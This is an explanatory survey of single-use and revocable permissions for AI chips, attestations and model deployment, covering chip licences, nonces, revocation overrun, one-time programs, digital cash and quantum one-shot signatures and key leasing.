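# Single-use and revocable authorisations for AI compute, attestations and model deployment

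## What makes a permission single-use or cancellable

Governments and companies control the use of artificial intelligence partly by granting or withholding permission. A regulator can permit a firm to run a certain set of chips. A customer can agree to send data to a remote machine because the machine's hardware has reported which software it is running. A government can allow a developer to release a model and later withdraw that permission. These are all authorisations, and nearly all of them take the form of information that people can copy, keep and show again, such as a file, a signed report or a letter. An authorisation is single-use if whoever checks it accepts it once and rejects it every time after. It is revocable if the issuer can cancel it before it expires.

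*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a way for a regulator to let a company's AI chips run only for as long as the regulator approves. The regulator signs a chip licence, a small digital file that lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. The file contains an identifier for the chip, a serial number and the number of cycles. In Petrie's sample, that number is 10<sup>15</sup>, which lasts about a week on a chip running at 1.65 billion cycles a second. The chip counts down the cycles and halts at zero. But if the chip checks only the signature, the owner can copy the file before loading it, then load the copy when the week is up. The copy is identical to the original, so its signature is still valid, and the owner can repeat this indefinitely.

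(A chip licence is a different thing from an export licence, which is a government's legal permission to send controlled goods or technology abroad. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the same warning, and the two do get mixed up.)

### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses two linked numbers: a private key, which the signatory keeps secret, and a public key, which the signatory publishes. To sign a message, software condenses it into a short digest and combines the digest with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the result against the message. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard for digital signatures, a successful check is evidence that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. If an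 owner changed 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> in the file, the check would fail.

Checking a signed permission takes only three inputs (the message, the signature and the public key). Using the permission changes none of them, so the check gives the same result every time. Detecting reuse therefore requires a trace of earlier use outside the permission file, in the device's memory, the issuer's records, or a physical object that use alters.

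### Four ways to stop reuse

The simplest remedy for reuse is a spent list, a record of used authorisations against which the checker compares each new one. Privacy Pass is a scheme in which websites accept anonymous tokens as a sign that a visitor is probably not a bot. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) specifies that the website checks that the expected issuer produced the token and that nobody has already redeemed it for that request. A spent list grows with use, and all checkers must share the same list, because two checkers with separate lists would each accept the same authorisation once.

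A monotonic counter, a stored number that can go up but never down, shrinks the list to a single entry. The issuer numbers its chip licences in order. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than the counter, then raises the counter to that number. A chip that has accepted number 7 will therefore never accept number 6, even if number 6 was never used. The hard part is ensuring that the counter can never go down. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning tiny fuses in the chip one after another, which works for rare events such as activating a chip licence, but the fuses eventually run out. Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits of this kind. Fifty bits spread over five years would allow a new chip licence about every five weeks, so the regulator would have to make each licence large.

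A nonce removes the need for a long memory. It is a value used only once, included in a request so that the reply is valid for that request alone. The chip generates a nonce and sends it to the regulator, which signs a reply containing it. The chip accepts only a reply with that nonce, so an old reply cannot be reused. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives two ways to keep nonces from repeating: join the circuit's identifier to a counter, or draw a 128-bit random number. Petrie estimates that a random nonce has about a 10<sup>-25</sup> chance of matching an earlier one, even after trillions of chip licences. Every permission requires a round trip between the chip and the regulator, although in an emergency a courier could carry the messages on a storage device.

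The remaining way is to tie the permission to an object that is hard to copy, as a paper banknote is. In hardware, a physical unclonable function similarly derives a key from accidental manufacturing variations in a component. O'Gara and colleagues describe protective enclosures built on this principle, where opening the enclosure changes the measurements so that they no longer produce the key. Cryptographers have also proposed permissions made of quantum states, which physics prevents anyone from copying in general. An uncopyable object guarantees that there is only one of it, but a person or process must still invalidate it after use to make the permission single-use.

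### When the permission rests on a machine's report

Some authorisations depend on what a machine is doing. For those, the copied item is usually an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that states its identity and the software it is running. These reports often come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats NVIDIA's H100 as the most relevant case for AI because its TEE is on the AI chip itself. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, the chip verifies its own firmware as it starts, and a second processor can verify the resulting reports.

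*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a reference document from the body that sets internet standards. It distinguishes the attester, which is the machine that reports, from the verifier, which appraises the report, and the relying party, which acts on the result. In the "passport" model, the machine sends its report to the verifier and gets back a result that it can keep and show to one relying party after another. In the "background-check" model, the relying party passes the machine's report to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model is convenient, but its results, like a copied file, can be reused after they are out of date. A machine can pass inspection on Monday, change its software on Tuesday and show Monday's result on Wednesday.

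The usual fix is again a nonce, as Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026) note in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*. The party that must not accept an old message generates it, which is the chip for a chip licence and the remote verifier for an attestation. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that in many TEEs the only clock lies outside the protected part, so the TEE cannot trust it. They also concede that no method can fully guarantee that a report is still current, because the machine's state might change immediately after it produces the report. O'Gara and colleagues caution that existing TEEs lack the physical security to withstand an attacker who owns the machine, which is the normal situation when a regulator is checking a company.

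### Three ways to cancel

Preventing reuse does not stop a holder from using a permission for the first time or finishing a use already under way. To stop either, the issuer needs a way to cancel the permission.

The issuer can publish a list of cancelled permissions, which every checker downloads and consults. This works well when checkers want to know whether a permission has been cancelled. But a chip's owner who wants to evade a cancellation can disconnect the chip from the network or give it an outdated list. Petrie's 2025 paper rejects any scheme based on an "off" message because nobody can reliably deliver one to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

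The checker can also query the issuer at each use, so a cancellation takes effect at the next query. Every use then depends on the issuer's servers, and the designers must decide whether the checker should accept permissions when it can't reach them. Accepting them lets an attacker use a cancelled permission by blocking the query, while rejecting them means an outage stops everyone.

An issuer can also grant short permissions and stop renewing them, so that they lapse without a cancellation message. Most proposals for AI chips take this approach. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a time limit makes a permission "effectively" revocable because the authority can refuse to renew it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite budget of operations, which lets governments impose a pause by withholding renewal. *Mechanisms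 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the regulator can make renewal conditional on the chip reporting its activity or location. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a draft scheme for prepaid access to online services such as AI models, uses a similar method. After each payment, the service returns a new credential holding the remaining credit, and it can end the session by not returning one.

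| Method | Memory | Connection | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent list | Grows with use; the holder must be unable to alter it | Only where several checkers share the list | None |
| Monotonic counter | One number that survives loss of power | None at the moment of use | None |
| Nonce from the device | Only the open request, if the nonce is random | A round trip for each permission | None |
| Hard-to-copy object | The object is the record | None, but someone must inspect or take the object | None |
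| List of cancelled permissions | The latest list | Regular downloads | Needed, to tell a recent list from an old one |
| Asking the issuer at each use | Very little | At every use | None, if each question carries a nonce |
| Short permissions without renewal | The remaining allowance | At every renewal | A clock, or a meter of work done |

### The overrun

No cancellation is instant. The overrun is the use still possible after the issuer has decided to cancel, and it has three parts:

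overrun = allowance left on the device + permissions issued but unused + use during the delay before the cancellation is noticed

The allowance is the amount of work a chip may still do before it needs a new chip licence. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips on weekly chip licences. On the day the regulator decides to cancel, each chip has 4 days of allowance left, and the company holds two unused chip licences for each, worth 14 days. The regulator's signing office takes 2 days to act on the decision and meanwhile goes on replacing whatever the chips use up. The overrun is 4 + 14 + 2 = 20 days per chip, or 20,000 chip-days for the company. (If the office issued nothing during those 2 days, they would add nothing, because the chips would only be running down an allowance already in the sum.)

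Unused chip licences cause most of the overrun, 14 days. Petrie (2024) suggests that regulators require an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. With that rule fully in force, the overrun would fall to 6 days. Daily chip licences would reduce it to at most 3 days, 2 of which would come from the regulator's own delay, which chip design can't shorten.

Shorter permissions also hurt honest owners. If a chip needs a new licence every day, a two-day network failure stops it. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends that licences stay valid for days so that people have time to restore contact. Any validity period trades the size of the overrun against the frequency of interruptions.

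The 20 days in the sum are days of chip operation, not calendar days. An owner who has stored unused chip licences can switch the chips off and run them for those 20 days next year, perhaps on the same project that alarmed the regulator. O'Gara and colleagues propose putting a tamper-resistant real-time clock in the chip, so that a chip licence expires on a set date even if nobody has used it.

### Five failures that recur

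The same few attacks turn up in almost every scheme, and Petrie's 2024 paper already discusses all of them for chip licences.

- Replay is presenting a genuine authorisation again after it has been used, as the owner did with the copied file.
- Rollback goes after the record of use. The owner saves an image of the device's memory, spends the chip licence and then restores the image, and the entry on the spent list is gone. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old record carries a valid signature too. This is why so much depends on counters that physically cannot go down.
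- Use on several devices at once needs no tampering with any record. If chips have no identifier, or owners can change it, one file can serve thousands of chips, each with an empty spent list.
- Stockpiling is collecting permissions while relations with the issuer are good and saving them for when they are not. Nonces make this harder, since nobody can fetch the reply to a nonce that does not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues offer websites the same choice, between tokens that visitors may fetch in advance and tokens tied to a fresh challenge. Where each reply adds to the allowance on the chip, however, the owner can build up the stock inside the chip, and the issuer has to cap it.
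- Theft of the issuer's key defeats every method that relies on the issuer's signature. The thief can number new chip licences correctly and answer any nonce, and refusing renewal no longer means anything. The defences lie away from the device: Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each chip licence, and that different batches of chips answer to different keys.

### Compute, attestations and deployment

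How much these failures matter depends on what the issuer is authorising. With compute, the checker is a chip on the premises of the party it is supposed to restrain, so the main worries are rollback and physical tampering. Ansari's review of the literature rates off-switches built into chips as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes, whereas cloud companies can already close a customer's account. With attestations, the checker is elsewhere and can choose its own nonce, which prevents simple replay. The weak point is the signing key inside the owner's machine, because anyone who extracts it can forge new reports.

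Whether and how a permission can be cancelled varies most for model deployment. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, each request can be refused. If the customer holds the model, cancellation depends largely on where the decryption key is kept. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted model only after the customer's device passes attestation. If the key ever leaves the protected part of the device, cancelling the permission can no longer stop the customer from using the model, and unauthorised use can continue without limit. Cancellation may also be a purely legal act, as in the June 2026 order against two models of the AI developer Anthropic.

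A proof covers every attacker within its assumptions but doesn't show that anyone can build the device. An engineering design shows how the parts would fit together, and a laboratory test shows whether one attack succeeded on one piece of hardware. Systems in daily use show what goes wrong at scale, though mostly among users with little reason to cheat. Government cases show how long a cancellation takes, and how much of it stays in force, when the other side has a great deal to lose.

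## What proofs show about permissions that cannot be copied

A regulator cannot limit a permission to one use if it sends the permission to a company as an ordinary file, with no special chip, no connection and no record outside the company's own computers. The permission, the program that checks it and any note the program makes of its use are all bits on machines that the company controls. The company can save a copy of everything, use the permission, and then restore the whole machine from the copy. The restored machine is identical to one on which nobody has used the permission, so no program running on it can detect the earlier use and refuse a second one.

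The company can still copy the program and run it again if the program is encrypted or obfuscated (rewritten so that people can run it but can't work out its inner logic), because the company doesn't need to understand what it copies. A clock or a source of random numbers would make the second run differ from the first, but only if the company couldn't feed the program false readings. In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) start from this argument and look for the simplest hardware that would prevent reuse.

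### One-time programs

A one-time program can be run on only one input, which its holder chooses. Goldwasser and colleagues define such a program as secure if an attacker who takes it apart learns nothing that someone without the program couldn't learn by asking its author for a single answer. A program from which an attacker could extract two answers would not meet this definition.

The hardware is a one-time memory. It holds two keys and one extra bit, which starts at 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the memory checks that the bit is still 0, sets it to 1 and releases that key. After that it returns only an error message, so the user never gets the other key.

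The software is a garbled circuit, a technique that Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. The author writes the program as a network of simple logic gates and encrypts each gate's table of results, so that each row can be decrypted only with the right two keys. Every input bit has one key for 0 and another for 1, and the author stores both in a one-time memory used only for that bit.

For example, a program might take two input bits and have the secret answers 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible inputs. Memory A holds keys A0 and A1, and memory B holds B0 and B1. Each memory also releases a mask bit, 1 for A and 0 for B, whichever key the user asks for. The program's author combines every answer with both mask bits using XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, and encrypts the results.

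| Input | Secret answer | Bit stored in the row | Keys that open the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | A0 and B0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | A0 and B1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | A1 and B0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | A1 and B1 |

The user receives only the encrypted rows, in shuffled order. To get the answer for input 1, 0, the user takes A1 from memory A and B0 from memory B. Together they open one row, which contains 0. XOR with the mask bits 1 and 0 turns it into the right answer, 1. Every other row needs A0 or B1, and neither memory will now release its second key. The user can make a thousand copies of the encrypted rows without getting any closer to a second answer. (In a bigger program, the rows of the early gates contain keys for later gates, and only the last gates yield the answer.)

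The proof needs the mask bits because a malicious user can study the encrypted rows, take A1, and only then decide what to ask memory B. To show that this doesn't help the user, the proof has to construct a convincing fake program from a single answer, and the fake must exist before anyone knows which answer it should give. The last mask bit makes this possible because that bit can stay open in the fake until the user has chosen the whole input.

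"One-time" here means that the user can evaluate the program on only one input, but they can do so repeatedly. The user still has A1, B0 and the encrypted rows, and can recompute the answer for 1, 0 as often as desired or give everything to someone else. That is harmless if the program's value lies in its answers. But if the answer is a code that switches on a chip, the code can be copied like any other file, so the chip still has to record that the code has been used.

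The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), as nearly all of cryptography does. It also assumes that nobody can set the used bit back to 0 and that memory cells the device never reads never leak. The cells it does read may leak completely. Goldwasser and colleagues chose this design because attackers can recover secrets from the way a chip behaves while it computes, and a one-time memory never reads the key that the user didn't choose. They compare it with an older design, a fully shielded processor with a counter, which resembles today's TEEs. The shielded processor can use a much smaller program, but it uses its secret key at every step, and one leak of that key breaks the whole scheme.

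The hardware is simple, but the software is bulky. The number of memories depends only on the length of the input, while the garbled circuit grows slightly faster than the program's running time. A computation with a trillion gates needs roughly a trillion encrypted tables, and every further use needs a new set. One answer from a large language model takes more gates than that, so nobody is likely to sell access to such a model this way.

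Matthew Green, a cryptographer who worked on a later construction, explains in his blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022) that the one-time memories these programs require don't exist, which is probably why the programs aren't in use. Researchers have tried several substitutes. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) replaces the memories with off-the-shelf trusted computing hardware, using a genomic test as its example, and so again relies on trusting a shielded processor. Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues (2015) do without special memories in *One Time Programs with Limited Memory*, assuming instead that the device has limited total memory and can leak only a limited amount of data. Those assumptions are reasonable for a small sealed device, but not for a data centre.

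*One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, 2022) presents the construction that Green worked on. It uses counter lockboxes, which phones and cloud services already contain. A counter lockbox, as Eldridge and colleagues define it, protects an encryption key with a password and allows only a limited number of wrong guesses. It therefore keeps a record of past attempts that the user can't erase, which software alone can't do. The main drawback is the number of lockboxes that a program uses up, and Eldridge and colleagues develop several techniques for reducing it. A lockbox in the cloud also requires a connection to an outside party, which a one-time program was supposed to make unnecessary.

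### Catching the second use afterwards

If nobody has trusted hardware and the checker is offline, a second use will succeed, but it can still leave evidence. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) describes a digital coin that works this way. A customer can spend it in a shop that has no link to the bank. The bank can't tell that the coin was hers unless she spends it twice, in which case the bank learns her account number.

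The trick is to split the account number into two halves that reveal nothing separately. Suppose the number is u = 1011. Alice picks a random string a = 0110 and computes a XOR u = 1101. Either string alone looks random, but together they give the number back:

0110 XOR 1101 = 1011

A coin contains many such pairs, each with a different random a, and Alice fixes them in advance so she can't change them later. When she pays, the shop sends her a random bit for each pair. For a 1 she reveals a, and for a 0 she reveals a XOR u. The shop later passes her responses to the bank. If she spends the same coin in a second shop, that shop sends its own random bits, and wherever they differ from the first shop's, the bank gets both halves of that pair. With 20 pairs, the chance that two random sets of bits agree everywhere is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

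Alice could fill the coin with somebody else's number. To discourage this, the bank requires her to submit twice as many disguised candidate pairs as the coin needs. It makes her open a random half and signs the rest unseen, using the same kind of blind signature that websites now use to issue tokens. If more than a few candidates are false, the bank will almost certainly catch her.

Chaum and colleagues describe two further ways to cheat. In the first, Alice tells a dishonest shopkeeper exactly what she revealed in the first shop, and he hands the bank an identical record. The bank then knows that one of the two shops is lying but not which, and it has only one half of every pair. To prevent this, each shop gets its own fixed pattern of bits, and any two patterns differ in many places. In the second, the bank, which knows Alice's account number, invents a second spending to frame her. To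 prevent this, Alice adds extra random numbers to each pair and signs a commitment to them, so that the bank can prove its case only with values that she reveals by spending twice. Chaum and colleagues also allow a kind of cancellation. If Alice withdraws coins in a linked batch and spends one of them twice, the bank gets a value that lets shops recognise and refuse the rest. All of these arguments concern known attacks, and Chaum and colleagues call formal proofs of their protocols an open challenge.

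So without a connection or trusted hardware, an issuer can detect reuse later but cannot prevent it. The value of detecting it later depends on the penalty and on what the cheat has gained in the meantime. A bank can take back the price of a coin that was spent twice. If a regulator discovers in December that a company reused chip licences in June, it can fine the company, but the model the company trained still exists.

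Detection also needs somebody to report both spendings. Bob the shopkeeper sends in his records because that is how he gets paid. A chip licence, however, is spent on a chip in the company's own building, and the company gains nothing by forwarding a record that incriminates it. Conditional renewal would give the company a reason to report, because it would have to account for its old chip licences before it got new ones.

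### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

Quantum physics contradicts the premise that a holder can copy everything. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩ or a weighted combination of both. Physical operations act linearly on these combinations, so applying an operation to a combination gives the same weighted combination of the results for |0⟩ and |1⟩.

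Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Feed it the equal combination (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and linearity fixes the result:

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Two separate copies of the original would instead be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

These are different states, so the machine fails. This result, the no-cloning theorem, applies only to unknown states, and anyone who knows the recipe for a state can prepare as many copies as they like. Measuring the state doesn't reveal its recipe, because a measurement gives a single definite result and generally destroys the combination.

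*Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) describes a simple token of this kind, taken from earlier work by Ben-David and Sattath. The issuer secretly chooses a set A of bit strings and prepares qubits in an equal superposition of all of them. The holder can approve "0" by measuring the qubits in the ordinary way, which gives a string from A, or approve "1" by measuring them in a second, incompatible way, which gives a string from a partner set. The issuer, who knows both sets, checks that the string is in the right set and is not all zeros.

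In a toy version with two qubits, suppose A is {00, 01} and its partner set is {00, 10}. If the holder approves 0 and obtains 01, the qubits are left in the plain state |01⟩. The second kind of measurement then gives each of the four strings with equal probability, so the holder has a one in four chance of getting the valid string 10. With 256 qubits, the chance of success by this route is about 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>.

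### One-shot signatures

The issuer of that token knows its recipe and can make duplicates. One-shot signatures prevent this. The holder creates a private key, which is a quantum state, and an ordinary public key. Nobody, including the holder, can use the private key to sign more than one message. Messages, signatures and public keys are ordinary data, so only the signer needs a quantum device.

Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure as a circuit in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*. The holder's computer prepares a combination of many strings, each linked to one of many possible public keys, and measures only the public key. That leaves a combination of all the strings that are valid signatures under that key, half starting with 0 and half with 1. To sign the one-bit message 1, the computer measures the first qubit. If the result is 0, it shifts the whole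 combination to the half that starts with 1. It then measures the remaining qubits, which gives the signature and replaces the signing key with a single ordinary string.

For five years it was unclear whether such a scheme could be secure. Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry proposed one in 2020 but later had to retract their security proof because of a fatal error. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) gave a new construction and two proofs. One needs no unproven assumptions but applies only in the oracle model, an idealised setting where everyone can use certain functions and nobody can inspect how they work. The other covers real programs and assumes that a lattice problem called learning with errors is hard and that a strong form of obfuscation exists.

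Two papers improved on the first construction within months. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) reports that the first construction seemed limited to signing one bit at a time and repeated a large public key many times. The newer scheme needs the key only once. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) reduces the private key to a number of qubits proportional to the message length, though again in the oracle model.

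Muraleedharan and colleagues, who work at the companies BTQ and QPerfect, count the qubits and operations a quantum computer would need to create a key and sign one bit. The smallest version takes 206 logical qubits, which are error-corrected qubits each made of many physical ones, and about 226,000 operations to create a key. Its public key has only 4 bits, which is too short to provide any security. The largest version they count has a 180-bit public key and needs 2,438 logical qubits, with about 678 million operations to create a key and up to 761 million to sign. These figures leave out the obfuscation that would hide the secret defining the valid signatures, because every known method would make the circuits too big. Without it, anybody who reads the circuit can find the secret and forge signatures. The quantum part therefore has a design, but a secure version still needs a practical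 method of obfuscation, which is a different branch of cryptography.

One-shot keys are appealing for authorisations because a permission could be sent over ordinary communication lines and still be unique. Shmueli and Zhandry describe how this would work for money. Alice makes a one-shot key and sends the public half to the mint, which signs it. To pay Bob, she signs the public half of his key with her private key, which uses up her key. A regulator could sign a company's public key in the same way, and the company could then pass the permission on to only one buyer.

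The resulting signature is still a file that can be copied. The security definition rules out two different signed messages under one key, but it allows anyone to present the same signed message repeatedly. If the message reads "run for a week", every chip that receives it will accept it. If the message names one chip and includes that chip's nonce, only that chip will accept it, but an ordinary signature with a nonce would also achieve this. One-shot signatures improve on ordinary ones mainly when the holder has to choose later, and offline, which chip or buyer gets the permission.

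### Which programs a quantum state can limit to one use

A quantum state might also carry a whole program that stops working after one input. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012) proved in *Quantum one-time programs* that this is impossible for most programs. The attack resembles the copying argument, but the user doesn't need to copy the state. The user runs the program on one input and measures only the final answer. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, the result was certain beforehand, so measuring it doesn't disturb the state. The user writes the answer down, then runs all the steps backwards, which quantum operations permit, and recovers the original state. The only deterministic programs that escape this attack are "unlockable" ones, where a single well-chosen input already reveals everything about the program, so there is nothing left to protect.

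Randomised programs can be limited to one use if each run picks one of a vast number of possible answers, because measuring the answer then disturbs the state and the user can't undo the measurement. Gunn and Movassagh use this to build one-time tokens for any randomised program, with generative AI sold by the query as their main example. The user receives a small quantum token and an obfuscated copy of the program. The user can approve one input with the token, in the way described above. The program runs only on approved inputs and derives its random choices from both the input and the approval. The user's quantum device only has to store and measure a small state, however large the program is.

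The proof works only if every input has very many possible answers, none of them likely. If the most likely answer has probability 2<sup>-τ</sup>, the attacker's advantage in the key step of the proof is at most about q<sup>3</sup> × 2<sup>-τ</sup>, where q is the number of times the attacker queries the program. With a thousand queries and τ = 100, that is around 2<sup>-70</sup>. With the same number of queries and τ = 20, the bound is above 1, so it gives no guarantee. A request for a long story would probably meet the condition, but a request for the capital of France would not, and neither would any model set to always give its single most probable answer.

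Gupte, Liu and colleagues independently reached nearly the same construction in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) and also studied its limits. They prove security for all randomised functions in the oracle model, under a definition that lets the attacker undo a run as long as the run revealed nothing. Their positive results are narrower when the attacker has real code instead of an oracle, but they include signatures. In one of them, the owner of an existing signing key can hand out tokens that each sign one message, and the people who check the signatures change almost nothing. They also construct functions with highly random outputs that no one-time program can protect once the attacker has real code.

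Randomness can protect only part of an answer. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program whose possible answers to any given input all have an even number of 1s, or all have an odd number. The full answer is unpredictable, but whether the number of 1s is even or odd is certain, and a user can learn this for input after input by running the program backwards each time. A model whose wording varies while its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", stays the same would seem to have the same weakness. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption about which problems quantum computers can't solve, that no general method can turn every program into the least leaky one-time version of itself. Its positive result is for a narrower class called testable programs, whose holders can check that their quantum state is intact.

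Gunn and Movassagh suggest that their tokens could be an early useful demonstration of quantum computing, because the quantum part is so small. The classical part is large, since it is the complete model in obfuscated form, and their proof treats the obfuscation as perfect. Until somebody can obfuscate a program of that size, a user who receives the program can look for the model inside it and run the model without a token.

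### Leased keys and proof of deletion

The running-backwards attack matters less if the holder may use a program freely for a while and only has to give it up at the end. Certified deletion and key leasing use this arrangement. According to *Publicly Verifiable Deletion from Minimal Assumptions* (2023), Broadbent and Islam started this line of work with encrypted data that a holder can provably delete.

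In a simple version, the issuer prepares a row of single qubits. Some hold message bits in the ordinary form, and others hold random check bits in the incompatible form. The holder can't tell which are which. To delete the message, the holder measures every qubit in the incompatible way, which erases the message bits, and sends the results back as a certificate. The issuer compares the results for the check qubits with the bits it recorded. If the holder had already read all the qubits in the ordinary way, that would have scrambled the check bits, and the holder would get each one right only half the time. With 40 check qubits, such a holder passes about once in a trillion attempts.

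Key leasing extends this from data to abilities, a distinction that *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) draws explicitly. The owner leases out a decryption key as a quantum state, which the holder can use many times. When the lease ends, the holder runs a deletion procedure that destroys the key and produces a certificate. In *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023), Chardouvelis, Goyal and colleagues give a scheme in which the owner needs only an ordinary computer and connection. They prove, from standard assumptions about lattice problems, that no efficient attacker can produce a valid certificate and still tell apart messages encrypted under that key. *Computational Certified Deletion Property of Magic Square Game* (2025) likewise lets the owner check an ordinary string with an ordinary key. Key leasing doesn't need obfuscation,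 so it has a firmer theoretical basis than one-shot signatures.

Secure key leasing can cancel a permission only if the holder cooperates. A holder who refuses to return the key keeps a working one, and the owner learns only that no certificate has arrived. The usual remedy is to change the key and give the new one to everybody else, and *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) presents leasing as an alternative to this. Leasing therefore suits an honest company that wants to prove it has stopped. If a company refuses, the owner gets an early warning when the certificate doesn't arrive, provided that the lease sets a date for it.

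The certificate also covers only messages that the holder hasn't yet seen. If the leased key decrypts an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the holder can decrypt them on the first day, save them as an ordinary file and return the key with a valid certificate. Leasing the program itself would prevent this, but Ananth and La Placa achieved that only for certain evasive functions. These functions, such as password checkers, return "no" to almost every input, which a language model does not.

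| Quantum scheme | Hardware for the holder | Other requirements | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot signatures | Error-corrected quantum computer, and memory that preserves the key until use | Practical obfuscation; a trusted party to set up the system | Proofs, and a circuit design without the obfuscation |
| One-time tokens for randomised programs | Small quantum memory and a measuring device | Practical obfuscation of the whole program; a way to deliver the quantum state | Proofs; Gunn and Movassagh propose a demonstration |
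| Leased decryption keys | Quantum computer, and memory that preserves the key for the whole lease | A holder who agrees to delete | Proofs |

### Faulty hardware, stolen keys and copied results

Each proof assumes that some device works, and small faults in that device can do a lot of damage. In the two-bit example, an attacker who resets the used bit in memory B gets B1 as well as B0 and can open two rows. Resetting both memories lets the attacker open all four. In general, resetting m memories gives the attacker 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, so 20 faulty memories out of several hundred are enough for a million answers. Finding out whether an attacker can reset these bits requires laboratory tests on actual chips.

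Heat or stray radiation can also ruin a stored quantum state before its holder has used it. A company might then report that its permission has decayed and ask for another. With a plain token, the issuer can't tell a decayed state from one the company is keeping in reserve. Replacing the permission would give a dishonest company two, but refusing would deprive an honest company of one it was entitled to. A deletion certificate would show that the company no longer holds the original, but a company whose state has decayed can't produce one.

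The quantum schemes also fail if someone steals the issuer's key, because the mint's signing key is ordinary data. In Shmueli and Zhandry's construction, whoever sets up the system also handles a secret that defines the valid signatures, and Muraleedharan and colleagues warn that leaking any of it could allow forgeries. Anyone who knows the set A behind the simple tokens can likewise prepare more of them.

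The output of a single permitted use is also ordinary information. The buyer of a one-time program can publish its answer. A company with permission for one training run can copy the resulting weights and run the model on any suitable machine without asking for permission again.

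## Designs for licences that switch AI chips on

A regulator can use ordinary digital signatures, without quantum memory, to make a chip stop when it has no current permission. This works if the chip can count its own work and record which permissions it has used. Since 2024 engineers have worked out several such designs, one of them down to the number of transistors. All of them exist only on paper, and the figures are their designers' estimates.

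The idea entered AI policy in January 2024 through two think-tank reports. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation called it offline licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, used the term "operating licence" and compared it to the product licences that unlock commercial software. RAND's scheme, as O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, has a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when it reaches the limit. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, clock cycles, or data moved between chips. The choice affects which users are restricted. For example, metering data moved between chips would mainly restrict training runs spread over many chips and would hardly affect someone using a single chip.

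In a report, CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre chip, mainly to enforce export controls. If an owner turned out to have obtained chips illegally, the issuer would stop renewing the chips' licences. CNAS estimated that the necessary development would take 18 months to 4 years, and suggested starting with a firmware update for chips exported to places where smuggling is likely.

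### A licence in firmware

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's own components. Petrie's 2024 paper sets out the simplest licensing scheme that firmware could deliver, ideally within a year and on chips that customers already own. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware's version number is not below a minimum stored in the chip's fuses.
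2. The chip looks in its memory for a chip licence and makes four checks. The device ID must be its own, the licence ID must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be a reasonable number (not negative, for instance), and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it reports this and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it permanently stores the licence ID and then adds the allowance to its meter.
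5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip should burn the fuses before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, an owner who could block the write to the fuses would get the cycles and still have an unused licence. The chip should also read the fuses back before granting anything. Burning them takes a raised voltage, and Petrie warns in a 2025 paper that an attacker may be able to disable the voltage supply for a similar kind of memory.

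Petrie's design meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, their count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use, and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. A chip probably has several clocks, so it can compare them and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. Slowing the clock doesn't help the owner much, because at half speed a licence lasts twice as long but allows no extra computing.

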